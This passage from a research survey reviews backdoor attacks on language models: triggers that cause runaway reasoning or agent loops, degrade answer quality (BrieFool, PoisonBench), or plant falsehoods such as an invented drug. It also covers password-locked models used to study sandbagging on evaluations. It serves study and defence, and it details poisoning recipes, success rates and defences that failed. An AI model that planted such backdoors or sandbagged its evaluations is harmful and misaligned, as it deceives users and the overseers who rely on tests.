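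A length limit is less useful for agents, because an agent can get stuck after writing very little. Gao and colleagues trained coding agents to write programs that never finish when the trigger is present. With 1% of the data poisoned, both Llama 2 models did this on every triggered task and on none of the others. Agents that operate a computer issued commands that kept the system waiting, and shopping agents kept trying to buy a product whose purchase button did not work. These attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time, but with 20% of the data poisoned, and the shopping attack required the attacker to put the product on the website beforehand. A developer can contain such attacks by limiting the running time or the number of attempts.

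### Reasoning that is longer than the task needs

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives an attacker another way to waste computing power. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, distinguish overthinking from what they call unbounded drift. An overthinking model stays on the task and stops normally, but writes far more than is useful. In unbounded drift, the model strays from the task or fails to stop when it should, and often falls into a loop. Gao and colleagues' backdoors cause drift. In 2025, two groups published backdoors that cause overthinking.

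Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *BadReasoner*, built a backdoor with adjustable strength. The more often the trigger appeared in a prompt, the longer the model reasoned. In the poisoned examples, the model solved the problem correctly and then checked its work or tried another method. The researchers fine-tuned five open reasoning models on 300 examples, 200 of them poisoned, and tested each model on 100 questions from each of three datasets. The table compares some of these models with versions fine-tuned on clean data, using prompts that contained the trigger twice. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH-500 harder competition problems.

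| Model | Test | Tokens, clean model | Tokens, backdoored model | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | GSM8K | 130 | 458 | 61% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | MATH-500 | 266 | 859 | 28% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | GSM8K | 137 | 417 | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | MATH-500 | 226 | 871 | 45% | 76% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 145 | 424 | 88% | 88% |
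| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 273 | 891 | 50% | 78% |

The output became roughly three to four times longer, and accuracy rose in every row but one. Yi and colleagues suggest that the models benefited from more reasoning. However, the clean models are a weak baseline because their fine-tuning data rarely contained more than 500 tokens of reasoning, which may have taught them to stop thinking too soon. In one case, the poisoned model did better even without the trigger, with QwQ-32B scoring 86% on a set of mixed reasoning questions, compared with 52% for its clean counterpart.

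*BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) produced a much larger increase by fine-tuning six open models on 500 examples, 30% of them poisoned. The poisoned examples contained long passages that sounded like reasoning about the subject but did not help solve the problem. Triggered reasoning was between 7 and 64 times as long as normal, depending on the model, the test and the length of the passages. The next table gives the results for the longest passages, with changes in accuracy in percentage points.

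| Model | MATH-500, length | MATH-500, accuracy | GSM8K, length | GSM8K, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 17.6× | −37.1 | 62.6× | −81.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 14.9× | −8.4 | 63.9× | −5.3 |
| OpenR1-Qwen 7B | 10.7× | −9.1 | 51.3× | −26.7 |
| Light-R1-DS 7B | 16.4× | −23.1 | 57.4× | −85.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 17.1× | 0.0 | 54.8× | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 12.1× | −7.7 | 59.6× | 0.0 |

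Liu and colleagues claim that the backdoor leaves the final answer intact. That is roughly true of the two largest models, but two of the smaller ones lost more than 80 points on GSM8K. (Liu and colleagues describe negative numbers as losses in accuracy, and the table here follows that reading, although by the paper's formula they would be gains.) The evidence is thin because each test used only 15 questions, so one question is worth about 7 points. The researchers also removed outliers and degenerate outputs before calculating the results, which may have hidden some failures.

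The two studies may have reached different results on accuracy because they added different kinds of text. Checking a solution can expose a mistake, whereas thousands of words of filler add no useful information and may cause a small model to lose track of the task. Neither study tested this explanation directly, and they also added different amounts of text.

Backdoors can also make non-reasoning models produce long output. Li and colleagues trained four open models to respond to a short trigger phrase by writing long summaries, even when the user asked for brief ones. The phrase made summaries of legal cases 6.2 to 7.3 times longer and summaries of news articles 1.6 to 2.3 times longer, but changed the length of clean models' summaries by less than 7%. The difference between the two datasets roughly followed the training data, where the long legal summaries were about five times the length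 of the short ones and the long news summaries about three times. An automatic judge rated the triggered summaries at least as relevant and consistent with the source as the brief ones, so the models had not padded them with invented facts.

### Who pays for a correct answer

A correct answer that takes many times the usual time and energy does little harm to the person who reads it, but it harms whoever runs the model or pays for its use. Liu and colleagues estimated the time and energy needed by a 32-billion-parameter model on four A100 graphics processors. A normal response of about 300 tokens took 5 to 10 seconds and used 0.005 kilowatt-hours. A triggered response of about 10,000 tokens took 3 to 5 minutes and used 0.13 kilowatt-hours, or 26 times as much energy.

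Even a small share of such requests can noticeably increase the total load. If 1% of requests activate the backdoor and each produces 33 times as many tokens as usual, the service has to generate about 32% more tokens overall. At 5%, the total is 2.6 times as high as usual. Other customers may then have to wait, even if they never use the trigger. Zhang and colleagues cite the launch of DeepSeek-R1, when heavy traffic and reasoning that took more computation than expected led to disruptions without any attack.

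An operator that charges a flat subscription pays for extra tokens itself, but if it charges by the token, the customer pays and the operator may even earn more. *Securing Educational LLMs* (2025) uses the term "denial of wallet" for attacks that run up a service provider's costs, and *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) calls a similar threat "economic denial of service". *Chatter Attack* (2026), which concerns hostile prompts, notes that legitimate users can also end up paying, for instance when they give the model a document that contains the attack.

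The bill usually grows by a smaller factor than the output, because customers also pay for the text they send. Li and colleagues note that Anthropic typically charges five times as much for an output token as for an input token. At those rates, summarizing a 2,000-token article in 100 tokens costs as much as 2,500 input tokens. If a backdoor makes the summary seven times as long, the cost rises to 5,500, or 2.2 times the original. Some providers discount input they have already processed by up to 90%. With the full discount on the article, the cost would rise from 700 to 3,700, or 5.3 times the original.

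### Whether a correct but costly answer is degraded

Yi and colleagues' backdoor mostly makes answers more accurate, but it also increases the number of tokens used per correct answer. On MATH-500, the clean QwQ-32B used 273 tokens per question and got half of them right, which is 546 tokens per correct answer. The backdoored model used 891 tokens per question and got 78% right, or about 1,140 tokens per correct answer. Many developers would accept this rough doubling for such a large gain in accuracy. On GSM8K, the same model's tokens per correct answer rose from about 165 to 482 with no gain in accuracy. The backdoor can therefore be a reasonable tradeoff on hard problems, even though it wastes tokens on easy ones.

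Accuracy also doesn't measure everything the user asked for. A person who requests a brief summary may get one that is accurate but long, and so takes more time to read. Delay can matter even more, and *Chatter Attack* warns that a robot or self-driving vehicle may fail to respond in time if its model is still generating text. A strict token limit could have a similar effect in an ordinary application. If the software stops a model after 4,000 tokens and the triggered reasoning takes 10,000, the user gets no answer.

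Excessive reasoning can also make a model worse at its task. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) describes earlier studies in which this happened without a backdoor. When a question lacked essential information, some reasoning models kept repeating their reasoning instead of responding that it couldn't be answered. In software-engineering tasks, some agents kept simulating the results of actions they should have tried, and then acted wrongly or gave up.

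Overthinking backdoors are best classed as denial of service, because their designers train the model to write longer outputs and try to keep the answers correct. The lost accuracy in Liu and colleagues' smaller models was a side effect that made the attack easier to notice. An attacker who wanted wrong answers could train for them directly, without making the model write thousands of extra words.

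## Backdoors that make the model less competent but still fluent

When triggered, an ability-degradation backdoor makes the model give worse answers than it is capable of, while keeping them readable and on topic. For example, a solution to a maths problem may skip a necessary step, or a summary may leave out the main point.

Whether an answer counts as degraded depends on the model's ability. If a small model can solve at most 30% of a set of problems, a score of 30% shows no degradation, but the same score from a model that can solve 80% does. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses to a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it can do this under some reasonable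 prompt, meaning one that does not supply the capability. A prompt that included a French-English dictionary would not be a fair test of whether a model can translate French words. By these definitions, a model with an ability-degradation backdoor always possesses the ability but stops exhibiting it when the trigger appears.

The size of the degradation can be written as

$$D = Q_{\text{clean}}(t) - Q_{\text{backdoored}}(t)$$

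where $Q(t)$ is a model's average quality on prompts that contain the trigger $t$. The comparison needs a clean model on the same triggered prompts because some triggers affect quality by themselves. Suppose the trigger is a request for a short answer. A clean model solves 80% of problems normally and 70% when it has to be brief, while the backdoored model solves 79% and 30%. The backdoored model's score falls by 49 points when the trigger appears, but the backdoor accounts for only 40 of them, the difference between 70% and 30%. (These numbers are invented.)

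### BrieFool, one method for two objectives

*Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method, BrieFool, to build a harmful-content backdoor and an ability-degradation backdoor, which makes the two objectives easier to compare.

The trigger is an ordinary instruction about the form of the answer. He et al. mostly used a limit on length, but also tried a set number of sentences or paragraphs, a reply in French, and the active voice. The poisoned examples word the chosen condition in many ways so that the model learns to react to the condition rather than to one phrase. The attacker controls only a small part of the fine-tuning data, and users supply the trigger.

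For the harmful-content backdoor, He and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 2,000 examples from an Anthropic preference dataset, with different amounts of poisoned data. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests when the prompt also limited the answer's length.

| Poisoning rate | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15.4% | 8.2% | 26.0% |
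| 1% | 57.5% | 38.1% | 59.8% |
| 3% | 85.3% | 75.3% | 91.8% |
| 5% | 92.9% | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 10% | 94.3% | 91.5% | 95.8% |

Most of the gain came as the poisoning rate rose from 0.5% to 3%, or from roughly 10 to 60 poisoned examples. At 5%, the models complied with fewer than 4% of harmful requests when the prompt lacked the trigger. Two earlier attacks never exceeded 57.2% in the same tests, but they normally rely on a fixed word or phrase, and He and colleagues tested all three methods on varied instructions, which favored their own method.

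The ability-degradation backdoor was planted by poisoning 5% of the data and tested on two skills. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, was measured on maths problems from GSM8K, and writing was scored by an automatic judge. When the trigger was present, reasoning accuracy fell sharply in all three models, and writing scores fell clearly, but by less. Without the trigger, reasoning stayed close to the level of the clean models, while writing got slightly worse.

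He and colleagues show these results only as bar charts, without exact figures, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They also do not say whether the clean models had to follow the same output instruction as the triggered ones. If the instruction was a length limit, even a model without a backdoor may make more reasoning mistakes, because it has less room for intermediate steps. This could also help explain why reasoning suffered more than writing.

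The harmful-content backdoor's 94.3% success rate is the share of requests the model complied with, while the fall in reasoning accuracy is a loss of correct answers, which can't exceed the clean model's score. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show which attack worked better.

### Side effects on ordinary prompts

He and colleagues also tested the poisoned versions of GPT-3.5-turbo without the trigger on two standard benchmarks, MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Higher scores are better on both. The table also gives the perplexity of the models' output.

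| Poisoning rate | MMLU, harmful content | MMLU, ability | TruthfulQA, harmful content | TruthfulQA, ability | Perplexity, harmful content | Perplexity, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6 | 72.6 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1% | 72.3 | 72.0 | 0.473 | 0.470 | 1.31 | 1.33 |
| 5% | 71.5 | 70.6 | 0.470 | 0.471 | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| 10% | 69.1 | 67.2 | 0.472 | 0.467 | 1.35 | 1.43 |

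At 10% poisoning, the ability-degradation backdoor lowered the model's MMLU score by 5.4 points, and the harmful-content backdoor lowered it by 3.5. Fluency and TruthfulQA scores barely changed with either. The ability backdoor may have lowered MMLU more because its poisoned examples pair bad answers with legitimate questions, which resemble MMLU questions more than harmful requests do. The model could therefore apply some of what it learned from them to prompts without the trigger.

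The gap between the two backdoors is small, and the results have no error bars. If each MMLU score came from 1,000 questions, the number He and colleagues used to test reasoning and writing, its standard error from sampling alone would be about 1.4 points. A second training run might also produce different scores. The ability backdoor lowered MMLU scores more at all three poisoning rates, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but one model and one method are not enough to establish a general rule.

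### Defences against BrieFool

He and colleagues tested four defences, all on the harmful-content backdoor. Random filtering reduced its success rate from 94.3% to 93.5%. ONION, which looks for words that make a prompt less fluent, reduced it to 93.1%. Translating each prompt into Chinese and back reduced it to 88.0%. Fine-tuning the model again on ten ordinary and ten safety examples worked best, but still left it at 76.8%. The same fine-tuning cut the success rate of an earlier attack with a short fixed trigger from 53.3% to 5.1%.

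ONION and translation try to remove the trigger from the prompt. They fail against BrieFool because its trigger, a request for a brief answer, is normal text and keeps its meaning in translation. They would probably fail against the ability-degradation backdoor for the same reason. The result of the extra fine-tuning is harder to apply to that backdoor, since safety examples teach a model to refuse harmful requests and have no obvious bearing on arithmetic. The equivalent defense would be to train on good solutions, which He and colleagues did not try.

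### Lowering one quality at a time

BrieFool uses bad answers as training examples. An attacker can also degrade a model by poisoning preference data, much as Rando and Tramèr did to elicit harmful content. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used this approach to find which qualities of a response are easiest to lower.

Fu and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response separately for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. The attacker chooses one of these qualities and adds a trigger $t$, a short everyday sentence, to some of the prompts. If $y_w$ is the better response to prompt $x$ on the chosen quality and $y_l$ the worse one, a clean comparison $(x, y_w, y_l)$ becomes $(x + t, y_l, y_w)$. The model then learns to prefer the worse response when the trigger is present. Fu and colleagues favoured comparisons in which the two responses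 were about equally good overall, because a reviewer would find the swapped labels less suspicious.

They poisoned 5% of the dataset, or 3,098 comparisons, and trained 21 open models with DPO. A reward model then scored the responses for each quality. The table shows how many points the score fell below a clean model's when the trigger was present, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. The clean model's score is in brackets.

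| Model | Helpfulness | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 35.7 (46.0) | 27.2 (45.9) | 1.9 (47.9) | 0.4 (47.0) |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 38.0 (57.5) | 40.2 (59.9) | 18.1 (64.0) | 0.2 (63.5) |
| OLMo-7B | 21.2 (49.5) | 21.8 (50.3) | 16.0 (53.4) | 10.2 (53.1) |
| Mistral | 38.5 (58.8) | 42.9 (62.3) | 19.7 (66.7) | 5.8 (66.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.7 (64.1) | 37.1 (68.0) | 12.0 (72.3) | 8.1 (71.7) |
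| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.1 (65.1) | 39.2 (69.7) | 19.6 (73.9) | 11.6 (73.4) |

Across all 21 models, the average fall was 42 points for helpfulness and 36 for instruction-following, but only 12 for truthfulness and 5 for honesty. The pattern was consistent. In every model, truthfulness and honesty each fell by less than either of the other two qualities. (All of these models date from before 2025.)

Helpfulness fell much further than truthfulness, and the strength of the poison does not explain the difference. In the poisoned comparisons for truthfulness, the response marked as better scored 2.3 points lower for truthfulness on the dataset's rating scale than the one marked as worse. The equivalent gap for helpfulness was 1.9 points.

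Length may be part of the explanation. In the helpfulness comparisons, the response marked as better averaged 163 words and the other 230, so a model could become less helpful just by learning to write less. For truthfulness, the response marked as better was longer. But length cannot explain everything, because instruction-following also fell sharply, even though the two responses in those comparisons were almost equally long.

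The small falls in truthfulness and honesty may also reflect how Fu and colleagues measured them. Their reward model could not check facts and could only assess whether a response appeared truthful. It can easily detect that a response has ignored half the instructions, but it may miss a plausible falsehood. Truthfulness and honesty may therefore be hard to damage, or the damage may be hard to detect. The results also provide little evidence about backdoors that train a model to state particular falsehoods.

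In one of the largest drops, Llama-3.1-8B's helpfulness score fell from 64.1 to about 6, which is very low for answers that are supposed to be merely worse than usual. The output was probably still fluent, because the poisoned data contained normal, readable responses, but the score alone does not rule out refusals or useless text.

### Model size and side effects

Fu and colleagues found that larger models were not generally more resistant. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average drop across the four qualities rose from 16 points in the smallest model to 31 in the 14-billion-parameter model. Larger models also start from higher scores, so they have more points to lose. As a share of the clean score, the loss of helpfulness was similar in the smallest Qwen model (78%) and the largest Qwen model in the study (82%), but the loss of truthfulness rose from 4% to 26%.

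Without the trigger, the poisoned models' scores usually stayed within 2 points of the clean models'. One exception was Yi-1.5-6B, whose honesty score changed by 3.2 points without the trigger but only 0.2 points with it, so the attack on honesty failed for that model.

In another experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using five preference-training algorithms. They added poisoned examples containing a trigger to lower either helpfulness or harmlessness, which allows another comparison with harmful-content backdoors.

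| Algorithm | Fall in helpfulness, trigger present | Change in helpfulness, trigger absent | Fall in harmlessness, trigger present | Change in harmlessness, trigger absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2 | 12.3 | 22.7 | 0.7 |
| IPO | 29.5 | 21.4 | 15.9 | 1.9 |
| rDPO | 37.7 | 8.9 | 19.4 | 0.9 |
| SimPO | 32.9 | 8.5 | 22.2 | 0.1 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.3 | 9.0 | 19.6 | 0.3 |

With every algorithm, the attack on helpfulness had a much larger side effect than the attack on harmlessness. In the MMLU results for BrieFool, the ability backdoor also disturbed ordinary behaviour more than the harmful-content backdoor did. But the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table, because the measure of change ignores direction, so helpfulness without the trigger may have risen or fallen. Helpfulness and harmlessness also have separate scoring scales. On UltraFeedback, the attack on helpfulness changed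 untriggered scores by less than 1 point in all 21 models, which suggests that the side effect depends heavily on the dataset.

IPO, an algorithm designed to reduce overfitting, showed the smallest drops when the trigger was present, and Fu and colleagues call it the most resilient of the five algorithms. But it also showed the largest changes when the trigger was absent, so a developer who chose it for protection might end up with a model that behaves differently for all users.

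### How exact the trigger has to be

Fu and colleagues trained with one fixed trigger sentence and tested six paraphrases of it. The original sentence lowered Llama-3-8B's helpfulness by 48 points, but the paraphrases lowered it by only 2 to 19. Qwen-1.5-14B's helpfulness fell by 50 points with the original and by 4 to 29 with the paraphrases. BrieFool's harmful-content backdoor was much less sensitive to rewording, probably because its training examples already contained many wordings.

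Triggers that belong to an ordered series, such as years, generalised further. In another test, every prompt stated the current year. The training data were clean for two consecutive years and contained poisoned examples for the next two. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score stayed at about 63 for earlier years not seen in training. It was about 27 for the two poisoned years, and 28 and 32 for the two years after them. The model had learned something like a cut-off date, so such a backdoor could remain active long after the dates in the poisoned data.

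*PoisonBench* also tests a trigger that makes a model mention a chosen company, politician or political issue. Fu and colleagues tested backdoor removal only on this type of backdoor. Two methods removed it almost completely, but one requires knowledge of the trigger and the other requires the poisoned data. As with BrieFool, these experiments don't show how well the defences would work against backdoors that degrade ability.

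### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues studied the reverse arrangement, a password-locked model that performs poorly by default and shows its full ability only when the prompt contains a password. They built such models to represent sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on a test. A developer who relied on the test might underestimate what the model could do in dangerous areas.

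To lock a model, they fine-tuned it on two sets of examples:

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x, y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{weak}}(x)\} \;\cup\; \{(x + \text{password},\, y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

Here $\pi^{\text{weak}}$ is a weaker model whose answers the locked model learns to imitate, and $\pi^{\text{strong}}$ usually gives the best answers the locked model could produce. Swapping the two makes the formula describe an ability-degradation backdoor, where the model normally gives strong answers and gives weak ones when the trigger is present.

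| | Ability-degradation backdoor | Password-locked model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | Full ability | Weak performance |
| Prompt with the special condition | Weak performance | Full ability |
| Likely error in an ordinary test | The owner misses the weakness | The owner misses the ability |

Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance to backdoors but point out that a password reveals abilities the tester wants to find, whereas a backdoor trigger produces behaviour the developer wants to avoid.

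Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On coding and maths problems, fine-tuning on a single good solution often restored most of it. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from. Training on one type of problem also often restored performance on others, even when they had different passwords.

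Recovery was less reliable without good solutions to learn from. Fine-tuning on a mediocre model's answers restored only part of the ability, no matter how many answers were used. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct attempts, restored most of the coding ability but worked poorly on maths when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to reward. For the same reason, reinforcement learning failed completely on a model locked to produce random text.

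These results suggest that training a model to perform badly can hide an ability without destroying it. But they do not show that a few good examples would repair a backdoored model. A locked model performs badly on ordinary prompts, so ordinary training examples correct the fault directly. A backdoored model already answers such prompts well, so training on the same examples would probably do little to change its triggered behaviour unless some of them contained the trigger.

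The lock may also be unusually easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues found that very small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked by fine-tuning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, similarly warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals that emerged in training.

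Researchers have since found ways to recover hidden ability without ordinary fine-tuning. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), small random changes to a password-locked Mistral-7B improved its performance in all five repetitions when the password was absent, but not when it was present. This suggests that the changes disrupted the lock more easily than the ability it hid.

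*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's internal activity in its honest and underperforming states, using about 40 pairs of examples. The researchers tested it on eleven password-locked models, among others. They also used reinforcement learning to train a model that underperformed only when the prompt contained a cue suggesting an evaluation. Like a model with an ability-degradation backdoor, it has full ability by default and loses it under a particular condition. To obtain the pairs, the researchers had to run the model with and without the cue, which a developer who didn't know the trigger could not do.

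## Backdoors that make the model state falsehoods

A language model hallucinates when it states something false as though it were true. Models do this without any attack, often because they lack a fact and produce a plausible substitute. A hallucination backdoor makes a model do it when the trigger is present. Researchers use the word for several different effects, however, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others:

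- A planted claim is a particular falsehood that the attacker has chosen in advance.
- General fabrication is a tendency to invent facts on many subjects, including ones the attacker never considered.
- False confidence is a mismatch between how sure a model seems and how likely it is to be right. The answers themselves may stay the same.

Suppose someone asks a triggered model when a small local museum opened. A model with a planted claim answers as usual unless the museum is the attacker's target. A model that fabricates in general makes up a date and perhaps a founder. A model with false confidence makes the same guess it would have made without the trigger, but states 99% confidence when 40% would be justified.

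A planted claim is much easier to measure than general fabrication or false confidence, because a researcher only has to look for it in the answers. Measuring general fabrication requires checking every factual statement in answers on many subjects. Measuring false confidence requires getting probabilities from the model and comparing them with its accuracy over many questions.

### A planted claim about McDonald's

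In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to claim that McDonald's is an AI company. The trigger was the topic of AI companies, so an ordinary question about them could activate the backdoor. A language-model agent chose the trigger, wrote the poisoned examples and started the fine-tuning. With 100 poisoned examples, a complete run took about 21 minutes on one A100 GPU and cost less than a dollar.

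The researchers fine-tuned three open models on 1,000 clean examples and between 10 and 200 poisoned ones. For comparison, they planted the same claim with four older kinds of trigger, including a fixed odd word. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | Subject as trigger, 10 examples | Subject, 50 | Subject, 100 | Subject, 200 | Odd word, 10 | Odd word, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
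| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5% | 90.2% | 95.3% | 98.3% | 35.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 43.1% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13.1% | 23.3% | 43.7% | 63.1% | 68.6% | 90.2% |

Li and colleagues call 200 poisoned examples a rate of 20%, but if they added them to the 1,000 clean ones, the attacker controlled 16.7% of the data. The paper's abstract claims more than 90% success with a small number of poisoned examples. That is true of Llama and Mistral from 50 examples upwards, but Qwen never came close. With 200 examples, the subject trigger had the lowest success rate on Qwen of all five kinds. (All three models date from 2024.)

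Qwen's result is probably due more to the false claim than to the trigger. In a related experiment, the researchers trained the same models to recommend McDonald's whenever a user asked about fast food. With 200 poisoned examples, this worked on Qwen 94.7% of the time. Both experiments used a subject as the trigger and McDonald's as the target, but recommending McDonald's for fast food doesn't require a false claim. Llama and Mistral showed no such gap with 200 examples, so a false claim is not always harder to plant than a biased recommendation.

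The recommendation backdoor also started from a high baseline, since Llama named McDonald's in 33.4% of its answers about fast food without any poisoning. Ten poisoned examples raised that to 60.7%, a gain of about 27 points. The paper gives no baseline for the false claim, but a clean model would rarely list McDonald's among AI companies. If that baseline was close to zero, ten examples produced a gain of about 25 points, nearly as large as the recommendation backdoor's, even though the success rate was less than half as high.

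### What counted as a success

Li and colleagues wrote 50 test prompts and counted an answer as a success if it named McDonald's. When an answer was garbled or off-topic, a GPT-based judge checked whether the name appeared in a natural and meaningful context, but was not required to check whether the answer made the false claim. An answer could therefore count as a success for describing McDonald's as a customer of AI companies, which may be true. The examples printed in the paper do make the false claim, so this problem may have had little effect on the totals.

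The experiment shows that a model can learn to repeat one claim when answering questions on one subject. It gives no evidence that the model became less truthful about anything else. The researchers say they wanted the false statements to be highly confident, but they did not measure confidence.

With only 50 prompts, chance could easily move a result by several points; the standard error for Qwen's 63.1% is about 7 points. Qwen's success rate with the odd word fell from 68.6% to 62.8% when the number of poisoned examples rose from 10 to 50, which is probably noise. A single test of 50 prompts can only give multiples of 2%, so figures such as 98.3% must be averages or come from a different number of prompts.

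The results for the odd word are also hard to interpret because the questions containing it in the printed examples are about AI companies, and the paper has no results for similar questions without the word. A model trained on such examples could have learned to react to the subject instead of the word. The researchers did check general performance without the trigger by having GPT-4 score answers to standard questions. The models with the subject trigger scored between 7.1 and 7.2 out of 10, but the paper does not give scores for unpoisoned models.

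### Attempts to remove the claim

Li and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors from the Llama versions trained with 200 poisoned examples. They fine-tuned the model on 200 clean examples from another general dataset, and separately tried pruning, which set the less important half of the weights to zero. They also tested CleanGen, which checks tokens as the model produces them and replaces suspicious ones, and CROW, which trains the model to keep its internal activity consistent from one layer to the next. The table shows the backdoors' success rates after each defense, with the model's quality score in the second column.

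| Defence | False claim, subject as trigger | False claim, odd word as trigger | Recommendation, subject as trigger | Quality of ordinary answers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 100% | 96.3% | 7.16 |
| Fine-tuning | 68.8% | 74.5% | 73.5% | 7.13 |
| Pruning | 78.5% | 75.7% | 71.4% | 6.81 |
| CleanGen | 90.2% | 70.6% | 75.5% | 7.16 |
| CROW | 93.1% | 64.3% | 89.8% | 6.27 |

None of the defences came close to removing the false claim. CROW and CleanGen worked much better when the trigger was an odd word than when it was a subject. The researchers suspect that an ordinary question and a fluent answer cause no abrupt change in the model's internal activity, which leaves CROW little to correct. CROW also lowered the quality of ordinary answers by almost a point.

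Fine-tuning worked best against the subject trigger, but the test may understate its effectiveness. The 200 general examples probably included few or no questions about AI companies, so the model had little opportunity to relearn the right answer. The same researchers also trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to write favourable reviews of scientific papers that contained a trigger sentence. The backdoor worked on up to 56% of papers, and further training on new clean reviews reduced that to zero. Fine-tuning may have worked so much better there because the clean data came from the same task as the backdoor, although the peer-review backdoor was also weaker to begin with.

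Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to identify the triggered prompts in the recommendation experiment. It caught nearly all of those triggered by an odd word but only 5% to 8% of those triggered by their subject. A prompt with a subject trigger is an ordinary question about fast food, with nothing abnormal for GPT-4 to find. Detecting this attack therefore requires examining the answer, the model or the training data.

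The paper extends the method to false medical information, where 100 poisoned examples gave a success rate of 86.5% and 200 gave 98.2%. Medical falsehoods are a better test of whether a planted claim could mislead someone than a claim about McDonald's, which most readers can easily reject. Other researchers have studied medical falsehoods in more detail.

### An adapter that recommends an invented drug

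In *The Philosopher's Stone*, Dong, Xue and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who publishes a medical adapter and hopes that people will add it to their own models. The researchers trained such an adapter for the 2023 model ChatGLM2-6B on 10,000 Chinese medical questions and answers. When a prompt asked for an effective drug, the adapter was meant to make the model recommend an invented product from an invented company.

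With 100 poisoned examples, or 1% of the data, the drug's name appeared in more than 92.5% of answers with the trigger and less than 1% of answers without it. As in *AutoBackdoor*, the attack counted as successful if the answer contained a chosen name. Because the drug does not exist, any recommendation of it is false. If the attacker had chosen a real drug that suits some patients, the attack would be closer to biased advertising than to hallucination.

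The 92.5% comes from the simplest attack in the study, which added the same text to each poisoned example. Another version, called POLISHED, uses a stronger language model to rewrite the examples so that they read naturally. Its success rate on the medical adapter was below 20% at the same poisoning rate. Almost every rewritten recommendation was worded differently, and Dong and colleagues found that models memorise the target more easily when the sentence always begins in the same way. An attacker may therefore have to either use repetitive training data, which a reviewer could notice, or poison more examples.

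The study's other new attack, FUSION, combines a heavily poisoned adapter with a clean one. The researchers tested it only on LLaMA models, where the target was a phishing link instead of a drug. These experiments included truthfulness tests covering misinformation, hallucination, flattery of the user and false premises in questions. The backdoored models did about as well as clean ones, and at a poisoning rate of 5%, FUSION improved scores in all four areas. A user who chose an adapter for its truthfulness scores could end up with a poisoned one.

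Dong and colleagues also tested three defences on the LLaMA adapters. The largest singular values of an adapter's matrices, which measure how strongly it can change the model's internal activity, did not reliably separate poisoned adapters from clean ones. Six hundred prompts designed to resemble possible triggers produced the phishing link in at most 3.7% of answers. The attack's success rate stayed high after further training on clean data for twice as many steps as the original training. They did not run these tests on the medical adapter.

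### No demonstration of general fabrication

In both *AutoBackdoor* and the medical adapter study, the attacker wrote the falsehoods in advance. Neither study tests whether the trigger makes a model generate new falsehoods about subjects missing from the poisoned data, so neither shows that a backdoor can make a model fabricate more generally.

A few other experiments come closer. In Khilar's example of the capital cities, the model learns to repeat the user's guess, and could do so for countries that the poisoned examples never mentioned, but the user supplies the falsehood, so the model doesn't have to invent one. The models that Shu and colleagues trained to refuse requests invented some false reasons, but the models had no trigger, and the falsehoods were only excuses for not answering.

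The attack on truthfulness in *PoisonBench* comes closest to general fabrication, because it covered a wide range of prompts and did not plant any particular false claim. But its scores came from a reward model that could not check facts. To demonstrate general fabrication, researchers would need to run a similar attack and check each statement from both the clean and backdoored models against a reliable source.

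Teaching a model to fabricate in general might be harder than planting a particular claim. A model can learn a claim by memorising a few words, but it would have to learn a habit of inventing from many unrelated examples. However, models already invent facts when they lack knowledge, so an attacker might only have to strengthen that tendency. These experiments do not show whether general fabrication is harder to teach.

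### False doubt and false confidence

A model's confidence can mean the tone of its answer or the probability it assigns to the answer. A model that has learned a planted claim may state it in a confident tone and also give it a high probability, but it may do only one of these. Many systems use the probability to decide when a person should check an answer, so an attacker has a reason to alter that probability.

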